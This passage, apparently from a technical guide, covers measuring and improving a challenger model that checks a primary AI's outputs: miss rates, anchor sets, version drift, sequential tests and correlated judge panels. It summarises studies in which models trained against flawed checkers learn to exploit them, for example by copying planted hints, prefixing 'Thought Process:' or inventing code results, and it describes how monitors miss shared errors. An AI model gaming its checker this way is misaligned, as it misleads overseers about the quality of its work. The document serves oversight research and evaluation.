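β rises whenever r is larger than s. In the table, r is six-sevenths and s is zero. If s were one half, β would still double, from 30% to 60%, but escaped errors would fall from 3% of outputs to 1.5%. A rising β therefore doesn't by itself mean that more errors escape, and it needs reading together with q × β.

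### Retraining a real primary

Rajput and colleagues tried this kind of training on real models in the retraining experiment described earlier. The primary was Qwen2.5-7B, the challenger was GPT-4o mini, and a teacher model supplied a replacement for each flagged answer. After each round, they retrained the primary from its original weights on all the replacements collected so far.

The training raised the error rate of the delivered answers to as much as 32%, compared with about 13% when the same system ran without training. The challenger's own estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% throughout. The challenger made this estimate by judging the delivered answers, most of which it had already passed, so it had little chance of finding the errors it had missed the first time.

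The researchers also tried a smaller primary and other teachers, including a larger model from the primary's own family. Training made the primary worse every time. In the worst runs, its error rate approached 100% because training on the hardest cases had broken its answer format.

The primary never improved in these runs, so they can't confirm the calculation above, in which training removes the visible errors and leaves the invisible ones. A less important limit is that each run used a single random seed. The runs are still evidence that an estimate made through the challenger can stay flat while the true error more than doubles.

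### An error floor, so far only in simulation

If training never affects the missed errors, the escape rate stays at its starting value, q₀β₀, however long the training goes on. (The zeros mark values from before training.) In the example this floor is 3%. Rajput and colleagues also allow for some improvement on related mistakes. If training removes γ missed errors for every caught error it removes, and eventually removes all the caught ones:

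floor = q₀β₀ − γ × q₀ × (1 − β₀)

With γ at 0.2, the example's floor would be 3% − 0.2 × 7% = 1.6%.

Because no real primary had improved, Rajput and colleagues tested the floor in a simulation, with a simple classifier as the primary. The challenger passed everything in one fixed region of the inputs. Elsewhere it computed its own answer and flagged the primary's output if the two differed. The primary began with an error rate of 44% and the challenger with a β of 76%, so q₀β₀ was 33%. They ran eight rounds of training with each of 20 seeds.

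| Arrangement | Delivered error at the end |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 33% |
| Training on flagged outputs | 25% |
| Training on flagged outputs, and on passed outputs as if they were right | 30% |
| Perfect challenger | 0% |

After training on flagged outputs, the challenger's estimate of the error was under 5%. The primary's error rate fell to 30%, so β rose to about 82% with the same challenger.

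As Rajput and colleagues acknowledge, some floor was almost certain to appear because the design kept every error in the blind region out of the training data. The size of the floor in a real system is unknown.

They also simulated two remedies. Using four challengers, and flagging an output if any of them objected, lowered the floor from 25% to 14% but required four checks per output. Auditing a random 40% of items, and adding the errors found to the training data, lowered it only to 22%, because most of the audited items were cases the challenger could already judge.

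This comparison favours the four challengers more than a real one probably would. Their blind regions were independent by design, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The simulated audits also supplied training examples, whereas the audits described earlier were for estimating β, which takes a much smaller sample.

### Errors that training can spread

Missed errors can become more common if the challenger's verdict is the reward in reinforcement learning, because a wrong output that passes gets the same reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tested this on a small scale. A model with half a billion parameters had to convert six digits into twelve by a given rule, and the checker covered only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned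 the full reward.

Before this training, the model was right 30.5% of the time and the checker flagged 30.5% of its answers. Afterwards, the model was right 2.2% of the time and the checker flagged 0.6%. β rose from 56% to 99% even though the checker did not change. The same thing happened with all five random seeds.

The review *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of such verifier errors and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Random mistakes mostly slow training because they offer no pattern to learn, but mistakes that the model can reliably trigger can stall or ruin training. In one study, a judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, in a study with incomplete programming tests, the share of wrong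 programs accepted did not grow over 800 training steps.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared flaws by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker of long sums. When the checker also accepted answers that were roughly right, β reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and the model stopped improving. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code and invent its result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to the front of its usual working, and accuracy stalled at 64%.

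A lower β at the start did not guarantee better training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training with it went worse, probably because it pushed the model's answers in one direction.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why training spreads some missed errors and suppresses others. A tiny model learned single-digit multiplication from a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. If the checker accepted the same wrong answer on most problems, training tended to make that answer more common. If it did so on only a few, the penalties from the other problems usually eliminated the answer, though the result depended on the size of the training steps.

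They then compared two repairs to the checker that removed equally many wrong acceptances. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. After training, the first repair left the model more accurate than the second did, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at another, a difference that counting the checker's errors would not have revealed. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the figures won't carry over to a language model, but the result is a reason to look first at missed errors that the primary repeats across many tasks.

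*Checking the Checkers* also concludes that a single measurement of a checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy later in training. In one run it cites, the answer key was the majority vote over the model's own answers. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. The evidence for other kinds of checker is weaker. For checkers that compare answers with a trusted key, the review calls the point a hypothesis, supported mainly by Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which involved no training. The review recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

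An organisation that never trains a model can still produce a milder version of these effects by rewriting the primary's prompt until the challenger flags fewer outputs. This selects for outputs that pass the challenger's review, which may include wrong ones.

### Updating the challenger

Retraining the challenger helps only if its new labels contain information it did not already have. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested this with image-generating models. A fixed challenger's scores agreed less and less with an outside panel's as the primary trained. Over five rounds, the researchers updated the challenger on the primary's latest images, using the challenger's own labels. Each update restored some agreement, but only briefly, and the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

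Independent labels worked much better for Moya and colleagues, who used them to correct the primary's training and did not change the checker. They audited a random quarter of the passed answers, about 72 per run, and trained the model away from the errors they found, after which it was right 95% of the time. This small number of audits was probably enough because the task had one dominant error, copying the hint, which almost any sample would reveal. The errors in the simulation above had no such common pattern.

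### Reading a falling flag rate

In Moya and colleagues' training runs, the checker's final flag rate was almost the same with or without audits. It flagged 0.6% of answers from the model that was right 2% of the time and 0.5% from the one that was right 95% of the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that a full training record, including every output and verdict, can be identical whether the passed outputs are all right or partly wrong, so no analysis of that record alone can tell the two cases apart.

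A flag rate can fall for several reasons. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which flags fell from 140 to 85 per 1,000 outputs. The original 140 flags consisted of 70 caught errors and 70 false alarms, and another 30 errors escaped.

| Explanation | Caught errors | False alarms | Escaped errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The primary makes fewer errors of every kind | 8 | 77 | 3 |
| The primary makes fewer errors that the challenger can detect | 10 | 75 | 30 |
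| The primary makes as many errors, but they are harder to detect | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| The challenger has become more lenient | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| The challenger raises fewer false alarms but catches as many errors | 70 | 15 | 30 |

Easier work would look like the first row, because the primary would make fewer errors without having improved.

Checking the flagged outputs gives a first clue, the share of flags that are justified. This share falls from half to less than one in five in the first three rows, and rises to 59% and 82% in the last two. A rise suggests that the challenger has changed, but doesn't establish that it has improved, because the share also rises when the challenger becomes more lenient.

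The organisation can check whether the challenger has changed by having it judge a stored set of outputs again, using the same prompt and outputs already known to be right or wrong. If it flags the same ones as before, the cause is the primary or the work. If it flags fewer of both the wrong outputs and the right ones, it has become more lenient. The stored outputs have to reach the challenger the same way real ones do. If it normally judges many cases in one conversation, a test in a fresh session would miss the leniency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri found after earlier repairs.

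The flagged outputs would look much the same in the first three rows, so only ground truth for passed outputs can tell those rows apart. A random audit of 300 passed outputs would find about 1 error in the first row, 10 in the second and 28 in the third.

The organisation can check whether the work has become easier by running the old primary on a sample of current inputs. If the challenger flags the old primary less often than it used to, the inputs explain at least part of the drop in flags. If it flags the old primary as often as before but the new one less, the drop comes from the new primary, and the audit will show whether the new primary makes fewer errors or only errors that are harder to detect.

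If the flag rate falls after a release that changed both models, the old and new challengers can each judge outputs from the old and new primaries on the same inputs. Comparing the four flag rates shows how much each change contributed to the fall. Grading a random sample from each combination, including outputs the challenger passed, gives an estimate of how many errors the primary made and how many the challenger missed.

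## Measuring over time whether the challenger is improving

A challenger can get better while its miss rate rises, because each update to the primary changes the errors it has to catch. A monthly chart of β therefore can't show on its own whether the challenger is improving. It takes three measurements:

- A continuing random audit estimates how much error escapes now.
- An anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with known ground truth, shows whether the challenger itself has changed.
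- At each update, the old and new challengers both judge the old and new primaries' errors, which shows how much each model contributed to a change in β.

The audit has to continue even after months of good results. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves this for a related case, in which a company releases product changes that score well on an automatic evaluation and runs live experiments only on the doubtful ones. The share of released changes that do no good could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the company's data would be the same. Schultzberg proposes also running experiments on a random fraction of the changes that score well.

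### What an anchor set can show

The anchors never change, so if the challenger's verdicts on them shift by more than chance would explain, either the challenger or the way it receives its work has changed.

Scores often shift between versions of a model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average mark changed in every pair. Two newer versions were more generous, by 45 and 125 points, and three were harsher, by 19, 71 and 133. In two pairs the newer version also agreed less with the human marks, so a newer challenger isn't necessarily a better one.

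Having both versions mark the same 20 anchor essays would usually have detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100. A flag-or-pass verdict carries less information than a mark out of 1,000, so a challenger needs more anchors than an essay-marking model does.

An average can also mislead. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. The new Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Its scores had almost stopped separating good proposals from bad, but its higher average made it look more lenient. A challenger fails in the same way if it flags or passes nearly everything. An anchor set therefore needs both right and wrong outputs, with separate results for each.

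Anchors are a poor guide to the size of a change in real work. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors, but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, which could be chance. The new model was harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, so the average change depended on the mix of weak and strong proposals. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the other proposals (0.73).

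Some verdicts change even without a known update. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three commercial models judge the same 100 code changes twice, a few days apart, and each model repeated its verdict on only 86 to 91 of them. A tester should therefore run the old challenger on the anchors twice and count how many verdicts flip before interpreting the new challenger's flips.

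### What anchors cannot show

Anchors contain only errors that someone has already collected, so they can't show how the challenger handles errors the primary has just started to make. In Jiapeng Li's main experiment, three fixed judges assessed code changes from 35 coding agents on the same 250 software issues. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed 2% of one agent's failed changes and 69% of another's. All three judges tended to pass failed changes more often when they came from more capable agents, even on the same issue. The judges' scores on an anchor set would have stayed the same throughout, because the judges had not changed.

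The ground truth came from software tests, which are sometimes wrong. Another model disputed the tests on 23% of the failures that most judges had passed. But it disputed them no more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

The experiment also shows that reusing an old miss rate can make comparisons less accurate. Jiapeng Li used the Rogan and Gladen formula to correct each new agent's judged success rate with the judge's error rates on the previous version. This raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The organisation therefore needs a new random audit after each release to estimate β.

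### Comparing old and new versions

Suppose an organisation updates both models. Before the update β was 31%, and afterwards it is 42%. To find out why, a tester has both challengers judge a sample of errors from each primary:

| | Old primary's errors | New primary's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old challenger misses | 31% | 50% |
| New challenger misses | 21% | 42% |

The reported rise in the miss rate from 31% to 42% compares the old challenger on the old primary's errors with the new challenger on the new primary's errors. When both challengers judge the same errors, the new challenger's miss rate is 10 points lower on the old errors and 8 points lower on the new ones. The challenger has improved, but the new primary's errors are much harder to catch, with a miss rate 19 points higher for the old challenger and 21 points higher for the new one.

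The 11-point rise is therefore a 19-point increase from harder errors minus an 8-point decrease from the better challenger. Taking the changes in the other order gives an increase of 21 points and a decrease of 10. Neither split is more correct, so a report should give the whole table.

The new primary's errors matter most when deciding which challenger to use now. If the new primary is wrong on 4% of outputs, errors escape on 4% × 42% = 1.7% of outputs with the new challenger, compared with 4% × 50% = 2.0% with the old one. Before the update, the old primary was wrong on 6.1% of outputs and errors escaped on 1.9%, so the organisation is slightly better off now, despite the higher β.

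As in the crossed comparison, the sample must include errors that the challengers caught. If an answer key exists, the simplest way to collect the errors is to give both primaries the same tasks and keep every wrong output. Errors from a random audit also work if the tester keeps each error's sampling weight.

Both challengers should judge a set of right outputs too, to reveal any change in false alarms.

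The old challenger may not stay available. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the Portuguese essays but before a second set in English, so that model has no English results. A tester should compare the old and new versions while both are running, and save the old one's verdicts.

This table has the same layout as the crossed comparison with unrelated models, but it measures change over time. It can't show whether the remaining misses come from a shared blind spot.

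### How many errors it takes to detect a change

For two separate samples of errors, the usual formula for the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [β₁ × (1 − β₁) + β₂ × (1 − β₂)] ÷ (β₁ − β₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 30% to 20%, this gives 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 errors in each period.

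| Fall in β | Errors needed in each period |
| --- | --- |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| 30% to 20% | 290 |
| 30% to 15% | 118 |
| 30% to 10% | 59 |

These are known errors, drawn evenly from all the primary's errors. The monthly audit described earlier found only 24 missed errors, so it measures β about as precisely as 110 evenly drawn errors would. Comparing one month's audit with the next would reliably detect only a halving of the miss rate. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take about three months of audits in each of the two periods compared.

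An organisation can pool data from several months to reach that number, as long as neither model changed during that time. Pooling across an update would mix the miss rates from before and after it, which the comparison is meant to separate.

Archived errors are more efficient, because both challengers can judge the same ones and the difficulty of each error then affects both equally. Jiapeng Li gives the formula for comparing two coding agents on the same tasks, and it applies equally to two challengers:

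n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) ÷ Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the two challengers' miss rates, and d is the share of errors on which they disagree. Suppose the new challenger alone catches 15% of the errors and the old one alone catches 5%. Then Δ is 10 points, d is 20%, and the tester needs about 150 errors in total, compared with 580 for two separate samples. If the challengers' verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on 38% of the errors, and the tester would need 290.

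### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

A 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone uses it. If a team tests each month's new results against a known baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Testing more often makes this worse. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) shows that a measure of evidence can be valid at every fixed time and still fail when the decision to stop depends on the data, because an analyst could always stop at the most striking result.

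A team that plans a fixed number of tests can divide the 5% among them. Twelve monthly tests would each use a threshold of about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly risk at or below 5%, but detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would then take about 510 errors in each period instead of 290.

### A test that stays valid at every look

Another approach treats the test as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Take an anchor set of wrong outputs, of which the challenger misses 30%, and suppose the team wants to know if the miss rate has fallen:

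1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Draw a wrong output at random from the anchor set and have the challenger judge it.
3. Multiply the money by 8/7 if the challenger catches the error, and by 2/3 if it misses.
4. Repeat, and raise the alarm if the money ever reaches 20.

If the miss rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) describes the running total as the profit from a game you would not expect to win if nothing had changed. A player may get lucky in a fair game, but the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every verdict, for as long as it likes, and the overall risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) gives the general rule of raising the alarm when the money reaches 1 divided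 by the acceptable false-alarm risk.

If the miss rate has really fallen to 20%, the money grows by about 2.6% per check and reaches 20 after roughly 120 checks. The multipliers 8/7 and 2/3 suit a fall to 20%. Other multipliers would also be valid if they averaged 1 under a 30% miss rate and the team chose them before seeing the next verdict, but they might take longer to detect the change.

A team will usually want to detect rises as well as falls, in both misses and false alarms. That takes four bets, and each has to reach 80 to keep the total risk at 5%. This lengthens the average wait to detect this change to about 170 checks.

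### A trial with human-labelled anchors

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) applied this idea to a judge that scores a stream of AI outputs. When the scores fall, either the outputs have become worse or the judge has become harsher, and the scores alone don't show which.

The design adds 200 anchors that people have already rated. After every five outputs, the judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the system compares the gap between the judge's score and the human rating with the average gap at the start. On the main dataset, the judge rated five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The scores for each quality could drift up or down, so ten bets ran at once. The design allowed a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, so a bet had to reach 100 to raise the alarm.

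A separate monitor checked for falling scores on the current outputs. If both alarms went off, the system attributed the drop to the judge, unless the anchor alarm came more than 300 outputs after the other one. The 300-output window allowed for a delay in the anchor alarm.

Li first replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash without informing the monitor. The system attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, typically about 500 outputs later. Two of those alarms probably came before the change, since detection was 97% in a separate comparison of methods. On a second dataset, of summaries, the system detected the change in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the other ten.

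This was an easy test of attribution. The new judge scored more generously, and the monitor on current outputs reacted only to falling scores, so the system was unlikely to attribute the change to the outputs. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores. The system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the outputs in the other ten. With an allowance of 50 outputs instead of 300, it was wrong in 29 runs.

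For comparison, Li ran the usual test on the same anchor scores, checking a rolling window at the 5% level after each new score. This test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in the main dataset and 67% in the second, while the betting test raised them on 3% in each. A classical method tuned in advance to limit false alarms kept them to 8% on the main dataset, but it detected the change of model only 8% of the time.

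The runs for each dataset used the same items and the same two changes of judge, so they are better evidence about false alarms than about how often the method would detect other updates. Detection also depended heavily on the number of anchor checks. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 outputs, the system detected the change of model in only four of 60 runs.

Yitao Li's anchors are a fixed set, so they cannot show how the judge handles new kinds of error. They can also go out of date if people's standards change. The test pools all topics, which makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. It also tracks average gaps, so greater leniency toward bad outputs could cancel out greater harshness toward good ones. A challenger's anchor test can avoid this cancellation by using separate bets for wrong and right outputs.

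### How the measurements go wrong

Anchors stop working once the challenger has learned the answers, which can happen through training or because someone copies a few anchors into the prompt as examples. Public material is especially risky. Zhang and Yang took their proposals from conference submissions, and the newer Qwen model recognised 29% of them, compared with 12% for its predecessor. This is a good reason to use private outputs as anchors, although it doesn't prove that the proposals were in the newer model's training data, since a model might work out a title without having seen the paper.

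Leakage would also distort the comparison of old and new versions. A challenger trained on the archived errors would improve a lot on the old primary's errors but hardly at all on the new primary's. Keeping some anchors sealed and using them only occasionally provides another check for leakage. If the challenger starts to do better on the regular anchors than on the sealed ones, it has probably learned some of the regular ones.

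Errors found in the audit are valuable for training, but it is easy to make the mistake of using them for scoring too. The audit's estimate of β for the current month is safe, because the challenger gave its verdicts before anyone trained on the errors. But testing the retrained challenger on those same errors can understate its miss rate on unfamiliar ones. Suppose it misses 5% of the errors it trained on and 30% of the others. A test set with equal numbers of both would show a miss rate of 17.5%, even though the rate on unfamiliar errors is still 30%.

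The team can avoid this by randomly assigning each audited error to either the training set or the archive and never moving it. Errors from the same document or customer should go in the same set, because a challenger that trains on one may recognise the others.

Changes in the audit can look like changes in the challenger. If stricter graders start to count minor faults that the challenger passes, β rises even though neither model has changed. The definition of an error can even reverse a ranking. In Jiapeng Li's test on retail customer-service conversations, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark but 18 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. When the judge rejected Claude conversations that the benchmark had counted as successful, it cited a rule about tool use that didn't affect the benchmark score in nearly a third of cases. Two groups of human graders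 could also disagree about such a rule. When graders or their instructions change, the new graders should regrade some old outputs without seeing the earlier grades.

A change in sampling rates can change the unweighted miss rate even when the challenger hasn't changed. In the audit example, checking twice as many passed outputs would have raised the unweighted miss rate from 10% to about 19%, while the weighted estimate would have stayed at 31%.

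Finally, a model can change without any record of it, because some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version. Sunkavalli checked for this by having every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, with the randomness setting at zero. An organisation should use a dated version where the provider offers one, and log the version, prompt, settings and available tools with each verdict. If the anchor results then trigger an alarm and nothing in the log has changed, an unannounced update is a likely explanation.

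### A reporting template

The first part of the report gives the audit results. The results here are for the invented update above, with 100,000 outputs in each month. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary and challenger | Versions 1 and 1 | Versions 2 and 2 |
| Flagged outputs audited | 300 of 6,000 | 300 of 4,000 |
| Passed outputs audited | 1,200 of 94,000 | 1,200 of 96,000 |
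| Errors found in flagged / passed outputs | 210 / 24 | 174 / 21 |
| Primary's error rate, q | 6.1% (5.4% to 7.0%) | 4.0% (3.4% to 4.9%) |
| Miss rate, β | 31% (23% to 40%) | 42% (32% to 52%) |
| Escaped errors, as a share of outputs | 1.9% (1.3% to 2.8%) | 1.7% (1.1% to 2.6%) |
| False-alarm rate | 1.9% (1.6% to 2.3%) | 1.8% (1.5% to 2.0%) |

The second part compares the two challengers on the same outputs. The intervals are based on the assumption that the challengers disagree on a fifth of the errors and on nine of the correct outputs.

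| | Old challenger | New challenger | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of 200 old errors | 62 (31%) | 42 (21%) | −10 points (−16 to −4) |
| Missed, of 200 new errors | 100 (50%) | 84 (42%) | −8 points (−14 to −2) |
| Flagged, of 500 right outputs | 10 (2.0%) | 9 (1.8%) | −0.2 points (−1.4 to 1.0) |

Below the tables, the report should list any anchor alarms and any changes to prompts, settings, graders or sampling rates. It should also state where the errors in the comparison came from and confirm that nobody used them for training.

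In this example, the audits alone don't show whether β rose or fell, since the interval for the change runs from a 3-point fall to a 25-point rise. The direct comparison is precise enough to show that the new challenger misses fewer errors from both primaries, and there is no sign that it flags more correct work.

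## What to change when the two models miss the same errors

A stronger model or a better prompt may be enough to fix a weak or lenient challenger. The table covers the other common findings.

| Finding | Change to try | Result that would show it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The challenger flags less after a run of earlier cases | A fresh context for each output | Fewer misses on the same archived errors |
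| The crossed comparison shows an excess due to the pairing | A challenger from another family | A lower miss rate on the primary's errors at the same false-alarm rate |
| Another model catches many of the challenger's misses | Both challengers, with a flag if either objects | Fewer errors that both miss, in a random audit |
| The missed errors break a rule that a program can check | A rule or test | Fewer misses of that kind in later audits |
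| The challenger keeps missing one type of error | Training on audited misses | Fewer misses on errors it did not train on |
| Misses cluster in one kind of output and no checker finds them | Human review of that kind | Fewer errors left after review, in a random audit |

Before adopting any of these changes, a tester should compare the old and new setups on the same errors and correct outputs, as with an update to the challenger.

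Starting a fresh context takes almost no effort. It removes any leniency built up from earlier repairs, though it may bring back some false alarms. Song's comparison of new and old sessions gives little reason to expect any further benefit. Prompts are also easy to change, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that detailed instructions can make models flag errors in correct code.

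### A challenger from another family

Lu and colleagues found larger gains when models checked work from other model families, but switching to another developer's model doesn't always help. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 tasks in which a model writes a short program that calls several tools. Before the program runs, a checker lists requirements based on the task and the tools' documentation, checks the program against the list and sends it back for repair.

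GPT-4.1 succeeded on 65% of the tasks without a checker, on 85.2% when it checked its own programs, and on 86.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The Claude figure comes from only three runs, so the true difference between the checkers could be several points in either direction. LeVine and colleagues conclude only that the gain doesn't depend on using the same model to write and check the programs. They also measured success after repair, so the result doesn't show how many errors each checker missed.

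The two checkers may have tied because both worked through a written list, so they relied less on their own knowledge. The list's accuracy depended on the documentation. In a separate test with GPT-4o, LeVine and colleagues replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones, and success fell from 83% to 42%, well below the 60% GPT-4o achieved without a checker. A challenger from another developer would have worked from the same wrong documentation.

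A different model also raises different false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 from Song's earlier experiment. A keyword search attributed about 9% of their false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often an objection that a real tool or feature did not exist.

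### How much more challengers add

If one challenger shares the primary's blind spots, an organisation might add several more and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

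The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so an average over the nine judges is about as noisy as an average over two independent ones. Adding judges soon stops helping, because at the same correlation the result can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however large the panel.

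If the judges had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. On three other tasks, the panel did worse than its best judge.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
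| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Even when all the judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs in the first task, they were wrong 9% of the time. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one made up of independent judges.

The comparison favors the best judge, since nobody could have picked it without the answers. The sentence pairs were also chosen partly because people disagree about them, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But such disagreement doesn't explain most of the result. On pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench, which has definite answers, they were worth 2.0.

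Using judges from different developers didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same number of effective votes in a larger panel, but a better result. Its 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each, checked 12,726 labels on product descriptions, such as whether the text supports the colour "silver". The average correlation between judges was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within them. Each family had only one model, so the 0.53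 is the correlation between different prompts to the same model, and it shows how little a new prompt changes.

The panel was right on about 95% of the labels and its best single judge on 92.1%. Part of that lead comes from the scoring, which counted a product's original label as correct, without a check, whenever the panel agreed with it. An expert later audited 400 of these cases and overturned 3%. Allowing for such mistakes lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%, and nobody knows how the best judge's figure would change.

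Other results are also mixed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three models found more violations than single models did, with fewer false alarms. A panel is most likely to help when its members are about equally good and the organisation can't tell which is best. False alarms and the labour of handling them usually matter more than the price per output, which can be low (Scarinci and colleagues' 21 verdicts cost 2.3 cents per product).

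### Flagging on any objection

Kohli's panel voted, but challengers can also flag an output if any one of them objects. This rule catches more errors than voting but raises more false alarms. The table shows three invented challengers that each miss 30% of errors and flag 5% of correct outputs. In the middle column, they miss errors independently. In the next column, all three miss the same fifth of errors, and their other misses are independent. False alarms are independent in both columns.

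| Rule | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, shared blind spot | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One challenger | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Flag if most object | 22% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Flag if any objects | 3% | 20% | 14% |

Majority voting mainly removes false alarms. Flagging whenever any challenger objects reduces misses, but it can't catch errors that every challenger misses, and it nearly triples false alarms whether or not misses fall. Effective votes are a poor guide to this rule because they describe averages and majorities, while the rule's miss rate depends on the share of errors that every challenger misses.

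Suppose challenger A misses 31% of the primary's errors, as in the audit example, and challenger B misses 18%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 5.6% of the errors (31% × 18%), but an audit finds that both miss the same 12%.

In the month with 6,080 errors, A alone misses about 1,880. If the two models' misses were independent, adding B would leave 340 undetected, but it leaves 730. B is still a useful addition, though it catches about 1,150 of A's misses rather than the 1,540 expected from the separate miss rates.

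Replacing A with B may be the better choice. B alone would let about 1,090 errors escape, so keeping A as well catches only another 360. If A's 1,800 false alarms fall mostly on outputs that B passes, that is about five false alarms for each extra error caught. (Flagging only when both object would be worse than using either alone, with a miss rate of 31% + 18% − 12% = 37%.)

Repeated verdicts from one model add even less. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge model examined each record of an AI agent's work three times, and all three verdicts agreed on 357 of 400 records. Taking a majority vote tripled the running time with no measurable gain. Flagging a record if the judge found a fault in any of the three checks raised detection of one type of fault, but only to 36%. If 5% of records were faulty, this rule would lower the share of justified flags from 82% to 70%.

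### A strong relative or a weaker stranger

An organisation often has to choose between a very capable model related to its primary and a weaker model that isn't. The answer can differ depending on whether the new model will replace the current challenger or join it. Suppose the current challenger misses 31% of errors and the two candidates perform as follows:

| Candidate | Misses alone | Misses together with the current challenger |
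| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable and related | 20% | 17% |
| Weaker and unrelated | 35% | 11% |

The related model is the better replacement, but the unrelated model is the better one to add if its false alarms are tolerable. Knowing each model's general ability and developer would not have been enough to determine this.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the work, found 56 of 150 planted errors. A second review by the same model found 8 more, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. Together, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 missed 65 errors, compared with 54 if their misses had been independent.

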